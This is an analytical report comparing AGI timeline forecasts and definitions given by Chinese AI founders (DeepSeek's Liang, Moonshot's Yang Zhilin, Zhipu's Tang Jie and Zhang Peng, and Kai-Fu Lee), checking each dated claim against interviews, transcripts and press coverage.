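Liang's remark about a delay of at most a year suggests that he imagined AGI within some planning horizon, since it would be a strange thing to say about a goal thirty years away. But it was a loose phrase in a long talk, and the one-year figure comes only from someone's reconstruction of the talk.

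ChinaTalk had the impression that he was not racing against time and saw a great deal of work still ahead. That fits his relaxed remarks about overtime and his description of self-iteration as gradual, but it fits less well with his wish to spend all the new money on chips within six months if he could find enough.

### What the dated claims were about

Liang didn't avoid numbers in general. He gave plenty of them, for Chinese models, chips and DeepSeek's own plans.

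| Subject | What Liang said | Date, counted from May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models level with foreign ones | One or two years, perhaps this year | End of 2026 to May 2028 |
| Good supply of high-quality training data in China | Within a year | May 2027 |
| Proof that software for Chinese chips works well | Within a year | May 2027 |
| DeepSeek starts training a much larger model | End of 2026 if all goes well, otherwise 2027 | 2026 or 2027 |
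| Production of Chinese chips no longer the limit | Probably within five years | May 2031 |
| Continual learning | No date | None |
| AGI | No date | None |

He could put dates on problems when he knew what the solution would look like. Training a larger model takes chips that DeepSeek can order, and labelling data takes time and people. He could not date continual learning because nobody knew what to build.

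Liang gave inconsistent estimates of China's lag behind the United States. Within a few sentences, he put it at 12 to 18 months, then at 6 to 12 months, and then rounded it to two years. He wanted to cut it to six months or even three. He also said that China could not overtake the United States across the board while its computing power was an order of magnitude smaller.

Other remarks he made in the meeting also qualify his forecast that Chinese models would draw level. He said the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters at a time, while the largest Chinese ones used some tens of billions. DeepSeek's next big step was to be about 150 billion. Training a model on the American scale would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, and Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000. So he can hardly have meant that China would match the largest American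 models in 2026, and was probably referring to models of similar size or the ones that most customers use.

Either way, the forecast is about how Chinese models rank within the present generation of AI. It could have come true, with Chinese models replacing every American one by December 2026, without anyone having built AGI by Liang's own definition. In 凤凰网科技's summary, the forecast is followed directly by the qualification that this is not yet AGI.

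### Beside the 2024 answer

In 2024 Liang told Waves that AGI might take two, five or ten years and would in any case come within our lifetime. Nothing he said in the leaked record contradicts that. But when he met the investors, the two-year estimate had only two months left, and he told them that nobody had a working method for an ability AGI must have at minimum. He can hardly still have expected AGI in 2026.

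His five-year guess, July 2029, left about three years after the meeting for someone to solve continual learning and for AI then to go through a transition he thought might be long. That is possible if AI speeds up research as much as he hoped. His ten-year guess, 2034, is easier to reconcile with those steps, though he never chose between the two.

He had become more confident about the route to AGI. In 2024 DeepSeek had three bets and no agreed route, but by 2026 he had a single ordered list, which he described as his company's judgement. The bet on mathematics and code had paid off, since AI now outperformed the best people in both, but this had not produced AGI. Multimodality had been a bet of its own and was now only a component. He kept his 2024 idea that AI might need to learn in the real world, but now expected a model to learn first in an office and only much later in a robot.

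In 2026 he was also sure that DeepSeek would build AGI if its people stayed, whereas in 2024 he had been sure that AGI would come but had not said who would build it. He gave neither claim a deadline shorter than a lifetime.

Journalists were still using the transcript as a guide to his thinking in October. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) took his views on AGI from it and repeated that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the transcript.

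## Yang Zhilin's long interviews on Moonshot and AGI

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, gave a clearer date for AGI than Liang and then stopped giving dates. In February 2024 he told an interviewer that there would be "some degree of AGI" in three years. In a later interview about Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, he said that AGI might be a direction and that nobody would reach it overnight. His technical approach also changed, from models that read ever longer texts to models that learn by acting and observing the results.

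### Long context and the price of AGI

Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), a Chinese account that covers technology companies, published a two-hour conversation with Yang on 21 February 2024. ChinaTalk translated it in full as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. Moonshot was then a year old, and its Kimi chatbot was known mainly for reading up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once.

The interviewers asked Yang what he expected of AGI and whether it could come from the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, which only estimates the probability of the next word. Yang saw nothing wrong with that, because a model that predicts well enough can be both accurate and inventive. When asked for the capital of China, a good model puts over 99% of the probability on the first character of "Beijing", but when asked to write a novel, it spreads the probability over many words.

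He thought the way forward was a longer context, meaning the amount of text a model can take into account at once. He said every advance in language models had really been an increase in context. Word2vec, from ten years earlier, used about five words, later networks used twenty and then several dozen, transformers reached several thousand, and the newest models reached hundreds of thousands. He said a context of a billion tokens would solve today's problems.

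Yang gave no date for reaching a billion tokens, though he believed in a "Moore's law" of context length, meaning steady exponential growth. A rough calculation from his figures gives a date of about 2035. Contexts grew about a hundredfold between the first transformers of 2017 and early 2024, and a billion tokens is several thousand times more again, which would take eleven or twelve years at the same pace. Yang didn't make this calculation, and one good invention could invalidate it.

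He didn't define AGI in this interview either. He came nearest when he compared generality to a computer's ability to represent anything in 0s and 1s. He divided AGI technology into three layers. The bottom layer, scaling up next-word prediction, was the same for every company, and OpenAI was ahead on it. The middle layer had two unsolved problems: representing everything, including 3D worlds and all the files on a hard drive, in a single form that a model can read and produce, and the shortage of data. Yang described AI as a box with a power cable and a data cable, and said the next generation had to unplug the data cable and keep producing intelligence from electricity alone. The top layer was long context, planning and agents, where he thought a startup could still stand out.

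Yang also expected user data to eventually matter more than making the underlying model bigger, and he said a company that cared too little about its users might never achieve AGI. DeepSeek takes a very different view and treats products as a side matter.

The interviewers asked Yang how much AGI would cost, but never when it would arrive. ChinaTalk translates his answer as tens of billions of dollars, and another English translation has hundreds of billions. He explained the figure by saying that models had to grow by a factor of at least 100 to 1,000. Earlier, he had put GPT-4's training cost at some tens of millions of dollars. Multiplying that by 100 or 1,000 gives a few billion to a few tens of billions, so ChinaTalk's figure fits his reasoning better, at least for a single model.

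### "Some degree of AGI" in three years

Eight days later, Tencent News published a longer interview by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun, who lightly edited the text. When Zhang asked what Moonshot's second step would be after long texts, Yang named two milestones, both from the middle layer of his earlier scheme. The first was a "truly unified world model", a single architecture for text, images, video and everything else. The second was AI that keeps improving without data from people.

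Zhang asked how long these would take, and Yang said two to three years, possibly less. Zhang suggested that the world would be completely different in three years, and Yang agreed, given the current pace. When Zhang asked what would happen by then, Yang said that there would be some degree of AGI, and that AI would be able to do many of the things people were doing at the time and might do them better.

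This counts as a dated forecast, for February 2027, but a weak one. Zhang took the three years from Yang's own upper estimate for the milestones and used them in a question about the world in general. "Some degree" is also easy to satisfy. AI could write passable essays and code in February 2024, so a generous reader might have said the forecast was already coming true. Only a long stall in AI development could clearly have made it wrong.

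Yang had more reason than Liang to be optimistic in public, because Zhang interviewed him during a funding round that raised over a billion dollars and valued Moonshot at about US$2.5 billion. When Overseas Unicorn asked whether a model company should tell a story about AGI or about a hugely popular app, Yang replied that it depended on the investors' mindset. He added that AGI and the product were both goals in themselves for Moonshot.

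Yang seems to have believed in scaling. Zhang asked how likely the scaling law was to ultimately fail, and he said "about 0". He was much less sure where scaling would lead. When Zhang asked what he most wanted to know about the industry, he said he didn't know the upper limit of AGI.

Yang also talked about AGI on a Chinese podcast, First Push (第一推动), in 2024. AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder* gives condensed extracts. In them, he calls AGI perhaps the most valuable endeavour of the next decade and describes his team as people who believe that nothing else is worth doing in that time. He had told Zhang much the same. The decade refers to when AGI is worth working on, which is consistent with AGI arriving in 2027 or in 2040.

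### November 2024: the early stages

Yang met journalists in November 2024 to launch k0-math, a model trained to reason at length about mathematics. The technology outlet Aifaner (爱范儿) published part of the exchange on 19 November. One journalist asked him how far we are from AGI, which the earlier interviewers had not asked directly.

"I think we are still in the early stages," Yang said. He added that there was a lot of progress every year, and that last year's product would now feel unbearable to use. But he said models couldn't yet reason well enough, and their interaction with users and the outside world was too limited. He gave no number and didn't repeat his February forecast, which still had more than two years to run.

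He had also changed his view of the route to AGI, and now thought a model's reasoning set the upper limit on what AI could do. Pre-training, where a model learns to predict huge amounts of existing text, could drive improvement for perhaps another half or full generation of models. After that he expected most progress to come from reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. He said people can't write out the reasoning for every problem, but if they label a hundred examples, the AI can do the rest of the thinking by itself.

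k0-math showed how early the stage was. It outscored two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on four easier mathematics tests. But when asked for 1 + 1 it suspected a trick, pictured two apples, checked the result again with hours and only then settled on 2.

The table lists the timeframes in years that Yang mentioned in the 2024 interviews when discussing the future of AI or the industry, and the topic of the question that prompted each.

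| Interview | The question | Yang's answer | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseas Unicorn | Can a startup with few chips still aim this high? | Training a model with 10^26 calculations within a year | February 2025 |
| Overseas Unicorn | Is data running out? | Images and video will put off the shortage of text by one to two years | 2025 or 2026 |
| Overseas Unicorn | Will energy be the bottleneck in 2025? | Most of a model's computation may go on data it generated itself by 2025 or 2026 | End of 2026 |
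| Overseas Unicorn | Will a few strong models dominate? | Perhaps for five years; in fifty, AGI will be a commodity like electricity | 2029; 2074 |
| Tencent News | How long will the two milestones take? | Two to three years, possibly faster | February 2026 to February 2027 |
| Tencent News | What will happen in three years? | Some degree of AGI | February 2027 |
| Tencent News | Is China falling further behind? | In two or three years, top Chinese firms will have a better chance of leading in some areas | February 2026 to February 2027 |
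| Tencent News | Should startups hurry to find paying uses? | What matters is how AI changes the world in ten to twenty years | 2034 to 2044 |
| Aifaner | How far are we from AGI? | Still in the early stages | None |

Some of these statements are easy to misquote. Yang's answer on China concerned catching up. His figure of ten to twenty years was for how long AI will take to change the world, and he gave it to explain why he wasn't chasing quick sales. His fifty-year remark was about market structure, though AGI would have to exist well before 2074 to be as ordinary as electricity by then.

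### The Kimi K2 interview

The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, a 2026 newsletter article, summarises a 90-minute interview and presents it as being from that year, but the interview probably dates from 2025. It is about Kimi K2, which Moonshot released on 11 July 2025 according to AI Proem, and the company had reached K3 by the time of the newsletter. The newsletter also mentions an interview "a year ago" in which Yang compared his work to a journey into unknown snowy mountains, an image he used with Zhang in February 2024. The 90-minute interview is therefore most likely the 2025 one in which Yang talked about "the beginning of infinity".

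The English quotations include "Cloud" where Yang must have meant Claude, Anthropic's model, and "scaling load" for scaling law, so software probably transcribed or translated the speech. The ideas are clear enough, but the wording may not match his closely.

By this time Yang saw agents as central to his route to AGI. He compared a pure reasoning model to a brain in a tank, which thinks for a long time but has no contact with the world until it gives its answer. An agent searches, runs code, looks at the result and decides what to do next. He said that Claude was not especially strong at reasoning but very strong as an agent, so the two abilities can develop separately. He called coding only the fingertip of the hand and wanted an agent that could do general work.

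He also accepted that the industry had hit a "data wall", because the supply of good text was growing too slowly to train larger models. Part of Moonshot's response was Muon, an optimiser, which adjusts a model's parameters during training. The usual optimiser, Adam, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon takes the relations between them into account. Yang said that with Muon a model would learn as much from 30 trillion tokens as it had previously learned from 60 trillion. The rest of the response was reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own examples.

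### AGI as a direction

In the same interview, Yang said, in The AI Corner's English version, "AGI may be a direction. It may not be a certain step." He pointed out that models already beat 99% of people in mathematics and programming contests, yet nobody would call the day they first did so the arrival of AGI. He also compared AI to the steam engine, where the mechanical breakthrough came quickly but the economy took about a century to reorganise around it.

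The best argument for this view is that AI's abilities arrive unevenly. Suppose, hypothetically, that AI comes to match professionals in ten kinds of office work in 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2050. AGI arrives in 2028 if it means matching them in half of the ten, 2029 if it means six, 2040 if it means nine, and 2050 if it means all ten. Even someone who knew all these dates in advance would have to choose a definition before naming a year for AGI. On this view, a founder who refuses to name a year need not be hiding anything.

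But the argument only rules out giving a single date. In the example, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2050 under all four definitions, so a founder who thinks that way could give that range. He could also forecast how far AI will have got by a certain year, just as economists forecast a country's income in 2030 without naming the day it becomes rich. Yang did this in 2024 when he said there would be some degree of AGI in three years.

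Without a range or a description of progress, the claim can't be checked. A company that is only heading in a direction has no endpoint to miss, so it can tell investors every year that it is still on course. Under this view, Yan Junjie's salary pledge would never end, and Yang's remark that AGI is the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years would mean little more than that AI is worth improving.

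Liang's view that AGI has no critical point sounds similar, but he said any AGI must be capable of continual learning, an ability outsiders can check for.

Yang extended the mountain metaphor, saying "Maybe this snow mountain has no end" and that he hoped it had none. He was reading the physicist David Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* and liked its two maxims, that problems are inevitable and that problems can be solved. On this view, every solved problem raises another, so the work never finishes. That may well be true of knowledge, but it doesn't show that AGI has no arrival date. Even if progress has no end, people can still say when they expect to reach a given level of capability.

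### The milestones he did name

The milestones Yang gave in February 2024 are easier to check than AGI. The summary of the K2 interview contains no new dated milestones. Its advice to plan around specific capability thresholds comes from the newsletter, not Yang, though it follows naturally from what he said.

Yang was largely right about where computing power would go. In the K2 interview, he described it moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. He also expected more than half of computing power to go to self-generated data in 2025 or 2026, but outsiders can't easily check this because companies rarely publish the split.

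AI models still seem to depend on people for data, judging by Liang's remark in 2026 about how many of his researchers were labelling it. Yang said in 2024 that data was fairly easy to generate for mathematics and code, but that there was no complete solution for general problems.

There is no agreed test for a "truly unified" world model, so people will probably still be arguing after February 2027 about whether one exists. Yang also said that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond should be able to improve entirely on their own. That forecast can be checked only to the extent that the name "GPT-6" indicates a particular level of capability, and OpenAI decides what to call its models.

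### What he said in 2026

Yang Zhilin gave a keynote at the AGI-Next conference in January 2026. The moderator asked the closing panel about the next three to five years, but ChinaTalk's list of panellists does not include him. The Yang Qiang on that list is a different person.

At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that spring, Yang told a reporter that the long-run bottleneck might be the speed of building "token factories" rather than the ability of the models, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He suggested that the tokens AI agents generate could become equivalent to GDP, and that AI could multiply economic output several times or even by orders of magnitude. An economy ten times larger would be a bigger change than most definitions of AGI require, but he gave no date for it beyond "the long term". He also said that much in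 the standard designs of the past decade could still be overturned. Moonshot had just published a change to one of them, the way information passes between a transformer's layers.

Later in the year, in *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation*, Yang said that technological breakthroughs never happen overnight and that solving one problem often leads directly to the next. He mentioned the "long road of AI development" but gave no year for AGI. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, compiled the article from an interview. It is about what Chinese models contribute to the world, so it was an unlikely place for a personal forecast.

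In the same article, he wrote that AI now performs many knowledge-intensive tasks at a level comparable to human professionals. In February 2024, he had described some degree of AGI as AI doing many of the things that people do, perhaps better. Taken together, these statements imply that something very like his forecast had come true several months early, though he didn't say so or call it AGI.

His timeline has become vaguer since 2024, but not clearly longer. He may have backed away from a date as it came closer, and his November 2024 answer gives this some support, because he named no year when asked directly. Or he may always have thought of AGI as a matter of degree, so that "some degree of AGI" and "a direction" express the same belief. The second explanation seems more likely, since his 2024 wording was already gradual and he never withdrew it. He has not said what the next degree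 would be or when he expects it.

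## Zhipu's leaders on stage, in the press and in listing documents

Tang Jie, who taught Yang Zhilin at Tsinghua, and Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, both speak in public far more often than Yang. Neither seems to have named a year for AGI. Tang usually predicts the next technical advance instead, often for the current year, and Zhang's best-known remark about 2030 was about superintelligence.

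### AGI-Next, two days after the listing

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. In a letter to staff that day, which 陈归辞 (2026) published in the business newspaper 21世纪经济报道, Tang wrote that perhaps the greatest challenge was that nobody, "包括我们自己" (including ourselves), could yet give an accurate definition of AGI or a technical path to it.

On 10 January Tang brought several of China's leading model builders together in Beijing for the AGI-Next summit. Tang, Lin Junyang of Alibaba, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Zhilin gave keynotes, and Yang's was mostly about training models more efficiently. Tang, Lin and Yao then joined a panel with the computer scientist Yang Qiang. DeepSeek sent nobody because, according to ChinaTalk, it was busy with a new model.

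Tang told the audience that AGI was long-term work that would not bring quick wins. He chose his next steps by asking what people still do much better than models, and he gave three answers. The first was combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception, which he called sensory integration. The second was memory and continual learning. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and Tang wanted to add a fourth level, the written record of humanity. He joked that his own knowledge might count for nothing in a hundred years if it never reached Wikipedia. The third answer was self-awareness, which he thought possible and worth exploring, though he acknowledged that experts disagree.

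He gave dates for the stages that models had already passed. According to the English text in Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), he said models answered simple questions around 2020, learned arithmetic and basic reasoning in 2021 and 2022, and handled graduate-level problems by 2023 and 2024. In 2025 they made progress on Humanity's Last Exam, a test with many questions that a search engine can't answer.

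Tang gave no dates for the stages ahead. He said he and his colleagues had roughly defined five layers of machine thinking. He didn't number them clearly, but they seem to run from learning patterns in text, through reasoning, to self-reflection and self-teaching, then self-awareness and perhaps one day consciousness. This is an odd scale for measuring progress towards AGI, because a machine could do most office work without being conscious, and outsiders would have no agreed way to check whether it had reached the top layer.

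Tang said that in 2019 Alibaba asked him for a single slide on the future, and he called it "AGI-Next30", meaning what researchers should do over the next 30 years. By 2026, he said, reasoning had made real progress, memory was in an early form and consciousness was still exploratory. The slide was a research agenda running to 2049, not a prediction that AGI would arrive that year, though he evidently expected in 2019 that the subject would occupy researchers for decades.

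Discussing his plans for 2026, Tang said that a new model architecture combined with continual learning might be an opportunity to "make machines just a little bit stronger than humans". He did not say this would happen by December. He also expected sensory integration to let AI complete long tasks, which would amount to having an occupation, and said that AI could enter the physical world only after that. Liang also put robots last, but he expected AI to be building its own successors by then, a step that Tang left out of this sequence.

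### What the panel dated

Lin's 20% estimate and Yao's optimism were about whether a Chinese company would lead the field in three to five years, not about AGI. Wallstreetcn's summary attributes the 20% to "several core figures" and applies it to leadership in the next paradigm, but in the transcript only Lin gives the number.

According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin said on the panel that tasks confined to screens might be solved in 2026, and that over the next three to five years the excitement would come from agents in the physical world. He thought that AI with a memory like an old friend's, which doesn't need everything explained again each time, was about a year away. Since most intellectual work now happens on screens, solving every screen task would come close to the ordinary definition of AGI. Lin didn't draw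 that conclusion, and he may have meant something narrower, such as the tasks people already give to agents.

Li Guangmi, the moderator, said some people expected agents to handle one to two weeks of human work by 2026, and asked Yao whether that was realistic. Yao answered that companies could get 10 or even 100 times the return by deploying models better, even if the models stopped improving, but he didn't say whether the forecast was realistic. Yang Qiang described four stages in which control over an agent's goals and plans passes from people to the AI. He thought agents were still in the first stage and gave no years for the others.

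Tang made the most definite forecast, that a new paradigm would emerge in 2026. He thought continual learning, memory or multimodality could set it off. His argument was economic. If a company increases its training data from 10 terabytes to 30 or 100 and the gain is tiny, it has wasted the one or two billion dollars it spent on training. He proposed judging research by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resource. He also pointed out that companies once had a thousand times as much computing power as universities and now had perhaps ten times, so more people could look for alternatives.

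This explains why researchers wanted a new paradigm and had better means of finding one, but not why they should succeed within twelve months, since a badly needed method can take years to find.

By May, Tang had changed his emphasis. He wrote on X that the year's most likely breakthrough would be in long-horizon tasks, which take an AI many steps over a long period. His example, in a post that 网易 (NetEase) reprinted in English and Chinese, was a model that hunts for software vulnerabilities around the clock using a professional hacker's methods. As in January, his forecast went only as far as December 2026, and he did not say when AGI would arrive.

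Tang has also hinted at least once at when China will catch up. In June 2026 somebody online asked when Chinese models would reach the level of Fable, Anthropic's model. Elon Musk suggested the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied "不需要那么久" (it won't take that long), according to a Wallstreetcn headline of 19 June. He had been much less optimistic in January, when he warned that the gap with American models might still be widening. LatestLY's *Beijing-Based Z.ai Launches GLM 5.2 Open-Weight Model* presented early 2027 as Zhipu's target in its headline, although the article attributes the date to Musk. Tang's reply, like Lin's 20%, is about catching up, not about when AGI will arrive.

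### Zhang Peng and the year 2030

Zhang Peng made his remark about 2030 on 30 September 2025, when Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the week before that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could arrive by the end of the decade. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, had earlier suggested 2035. Reuters (2025) reported that Zhang thought the concept too vague for a specific timeline. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said.

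The Mainstream's *Zhipu AI CEO Says Superintelligent AI by 2030 May Surpass Humans* has the fullest English version of his next sentence, in which Zhang said that if AI matched or passed people by 2030, this "might mean surpassing humans in one or several aspects". VOI's *Zhipu AI China* gives the rest, that AI "will remain far behind in many other areas". VOI is an Indonesian site, and its English was evidently translated from Indonesian, because the article refers to "this breast milk technology" and ASI is the common Indonesian abbreviation for breast milk. The end of the quotation is therefore the gist of what he said, not his exact words. A subheading in the Reuters story, about surpassing people in part and falling short in many respects, supports that gist.

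All these articles seem to go back to the Reuters report, so they count as one source. Business Day (2025), a South African newspaper, and The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* have the same opening paragraphs under very different headlines. AI CERTs' *Artificial Superintelligence Forecast*, a page by a company that sells AI certificates, strayed furthest from what he said.

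| Outlet | Headline | How it compares with the remark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VOI | Full superintelligence "Can't Be Achieved By 2030" | Too strong, since Zhang said "might" |
| The Standard | Full superintelligence "unlikely by 2030" | A reasonable inference |
| Business Day | The start-up "downplays" superintelligence | Fair, with no date |
| The Mainstream | Superintelligent AI by 2030 may surpass humans in some areas | Close, but it can sound as if Zhang expected superintelligence by 2030 |
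| AI CERTs | "Zhipu CEO Predicts 2030 Timeline" | Wrong, since he declined to give one |

AI CERTs also reported that Zhang expected AI to outperform people at most intellectual tasks, with breakthroughs converging within five years. Reuters reported him saying nearly the opposite.

The Reuters story opens with the reporter's summary that superintelligence may be available by 2030 but will probably surpass people only in some respects. This makes Zhang sound more willing to forecast than he was. He seems to have meant that if people insist on talking about superhuman AI by 2030, they should expect it to be superhuman only in some ways.

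That part of the remark was already true when he made it, because computers had beaten the best chess players decades earlier. The other part, that AI will still be far behind people in many areas in 2030, could turn out wrong. If he is right, AGI in the ordinary sense probably won't exist by then. But the "many areas" might be mostly physical skills, such as cooking or nursing, in which case an AI could do most intellectual work and still fit his description. So the remark doesn't predict when AGI will arrive.

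In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang said the essential goal of AI is to achieve something like human intelligence with machines. He added that anyone who claims to have built it needs a way to test for it, which may be why he found "superintelligence" too vague to predict a date for.

### A definition with two heights

Tang defined AGI in a letter to staff on 11 July 2026, after saying in January that nobody could define it. In the letter, which 36Kr published in full, he described AGI as the sum of the intelligence of all humanity, not the wisdom of any one genius. He wrote that it should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, and called this the only standard for judging whether AI had really reached the summit.

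These two standards are far apart. One person worked out relativity, so an AI that matched Einstein would pass the relativity test but fall well short of all humanity combined, which includes every surgeon, novelist and farmer. AI might pass that test years or decades before it equalled the whole of humanity, and Tang gave no date for either.

字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山"* (2026) reports that a Google paper of June 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, describes a concrete version of the relativity test, in which an AI with only the information available in Einstein's time would have to derive general relativity on its own. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that AI obviously can't do that yet.

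Tang named three mountains that AI must cross on the way to AGI: long-horizon tasks, agent systems that run without people, and self-evolution, in which AI trains AI. After that, he expected AI to learn what "I" means, and later to reach human emotion and consciousness. In this letter, superintelligence comes after AGI. At the January summit, he had used the word for a computer that might exceed people in certain areas, which could exist long before AGI, so any date for superintelligence would depend on which sense he means.

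In January he had expected a new paradigm, perhaps in memory or continual learning, but in his July letter he wrote that memory, continual learning and self-judgement, which people had once thought would require a paradigm shift, were gradually ceasing to be problems. He argued that models that can read very long texts and look up documents were coming close to having memory, and that companies were releasing new versions often enough to come close to continual learning.

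Liang had told investors two months earlier that nobody had a working method for continual learning. The two men may not disagree much about the facts. A company that replaces its model every few weeks keeps its AI's general knowledge current, which is roughly what Tang described, but the new version still won't know who Xiao Wang is unless somebody tells it. Liang's standard was an AI that learns a particular job as a new employee does, and frequent releases don't meet that. Anyone who accepts Tang's looser standard sees one fewer obstacle to AGI and will probably expect it sooner.

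Tang did include a calculation about speed from the Google paper. If the number of AGI systems that the world can run grew tenfold every year, it would reach 100 million after five years, which implies a starting number of about 1,000. Tang accepted the paper's conclusion that such a population, sharing one underlying mind and freely copying experience, would amount to superintelligence even if no single system surpassed a person. The five years begin once AGI exists, so the calculation estimates the time between AGI and superintelligence, under a generous assumption about growth, and not when AGI will arrive.

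The letter's other number, two years, is the length of Zhipu's investment plan. A subheading in OhmyNews' Korean article *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* says that two years remain until AGI, but the text correctly describes the plan as two years of aiming at "the next high ground" of AGI without chasing short-term profit.

### Dates for spending the money

On 9 July, two days before Tang's letter to staff, Zhipu placed HK$31.375 billion of new shares. 字母榜 reports that the company's announcement promised to spend all the money by the end of 2027, a firmer date than Tang gave his staff. 字母榜 read the letter as an explanation of what the money was for. If so, the placement would provide funds for roughly the first eighteen months of the two-year plan.

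DoNews reported that Zhipu's shares had closed down more than 19% the day before the letter. 36Kr's introduction, in contrast, credits the company with holding its share price after the first locked-up shares became tradable on 8 July. The two accounts can both be right if the fall came after the placement. English-language coverage concentrated on the strategy. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* described it as a shift away from short-term commercialisation, and Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout* attributed the shares' strength, while other technology companies were falling, to the focus on human-level AI.

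In September Zhipu raised about US$5 billion more. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* reports that about 60% of the net proceeds, or roughly US$3 billion, will go towards the next generation of its GLM models and a "fully self-training system". According to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), the announcement describes a loop of recursive self-improvement, the English term for what Liang called self-iteration, in which each GLM model trains in environments that its predecessor built. The loop has three parts:

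- Models generate, check and select training data, with people inspecting samples.
- Agents turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them and write the programs that mark the answers.
- Models help to improve the software that trains and runs them.

According to 凤凰网's summary, the announcement describes what the company will build with the money but gives no date for closing the loop. A listed company has legal reasons to be careful about such dates, but Tang was also cautious in his own post on X a few days later. He wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, although "最小的循环已经存在" (the smallest loop already exists). 第一财经 (Yicai) reported the same caveat.

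Tang's evidence for the smallest loop was that Zhipu's own AI had taken two weeks to roughly triple the speed at which GLM-5.3-Flash runs on Chinese chips. He said the agents usually got stuck because they didn't know why something had gone wrong, rather than because they couldn't write code. A report that the system is 20% slower doesn't show which part is at fault, and each full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built quick, local checks that an agent could run itself to find out whether a calculation was correct, what was taking the time and which option was faster under which conditions. Using these checks, an agent traced one delay in moving data between chips and cut it from more than 30% of the running time to under 1%.

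People still set the goals, built the checks and reviewed every risky change. The AI had made itself faster to run, which saves money and may speed up research, but this doesn't show that it can make its successor more intelligent. The closest Tang came to giving a timeline for self-improvement was "still far". According to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, by 2 November he was describing self-improvement as a critical pathway to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight.

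In the same week as Tang's post, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. Like Zhipu, they gave no timetable, CNA notes.

Zhang Peng returned to the subject in a speech in Changsha on 9 November, which 王, 何 and colleagues (2026) reported for a Hunan news site in *张鹏：AI大模型正加速迈向具备泛化能力的通用智能*. He said large models were moving faster from memorising knowledge towards "具备泛化能力的通用智能" (general intelligence that can generalise). He listed four areas of work that remained before AGI: long-horizon tasks, autonomous agent systems, complete self-training and safety governance. Tang had said in July that Zhipu would spend its money on the same four areas. The report gives no year for any of them, and Zhang no longer mentioned 2030.

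## Forecasts with numbers from other startups and DeepSeek staff

Zhang Peng would not say when superintelligence will arrive. People at several other Chinese startups have given numbers more readily, though often for something other than AGI. The exception is Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI, who named a year for AGI itself.

### Kai-Fu Lee and "around 2030"

Lee gave his forecast on 7 December 2024, in a conversation with the chief executive of the technology outlet TMTPost at the T-EDGE conference. The last question was about o1, OpenAI's new reasoning model, which some people thought meant that AGI already existed. The interviewer asked how AGI should develop from there and what it would need.

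Lee replied that AI would improve faster than people and would one day be able to do more than they can, although perhaps not everything they can. He said that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had studied the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that AGI would take another improvement of the same size, which might come with GPT-6 or GPT-7. According to Lee, Epoch cautiously estimated that AGI may arrive around 2030, a prediction he called "quite reliable".

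Sun (2024) reported a different number in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*. Seven years from December 2024 is December 2031, not 2030, and the figure does not appear in the transcript that follows Sun's introduction. Sun may have counted from 2023, when GPT-4 came out, or heard the figure in a passage that the editors cut. The transcript is better evidence because it includes Lee's reasoning, even though it is an edited translation. Strictly, Lee's forecast runs to the end of 2030. A generous reading might allow another year, which would also cover the headline.

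Lee assumed, without arguing for it, that one more improvement of that size would be enough for AGI. He didn't name the Epoch study, but his description fits one from August 2024, which found that by 2030 a company could probably train a model as much larger than GPT-4 as GPT-4 was than GPT-2. That study forecast only the size of training runs, so Lee may have drawn the conclusion about AGI himself.

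His other remarks that day make a forecast based on size harder to accept. He said that making models bigger still worked but brought smaller gains, because the supply of text was growing slowly and large clusters of chips spend much of their time passing data around. He said a cluster of 200,000 chips might perform more like one of 100,000. He expected models that reason for longer, as o1 does, to be a second source of progress, and thought that larger models and longer reasoning together offered a path to AGI.

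A rough calculation shows why he needed the second source. Lee later described OpenAI's method as spending ten times more on a bigger model every year and a half. In *在AGI进阶之路上,轻量化模型是解锁未来创新的关键*, he cited Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 had cost over US$100 million to train. Between GPT-4's release in 2023 and 2030, there is time for between four and five such tenfold increases, which would bring the cost of a model to about US$4.6 trillion. Nobody is likely to spend that on one model, so AGI by 2030 would have to come largely from better methods and cheaper computing.

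### AGI as somebody else's project

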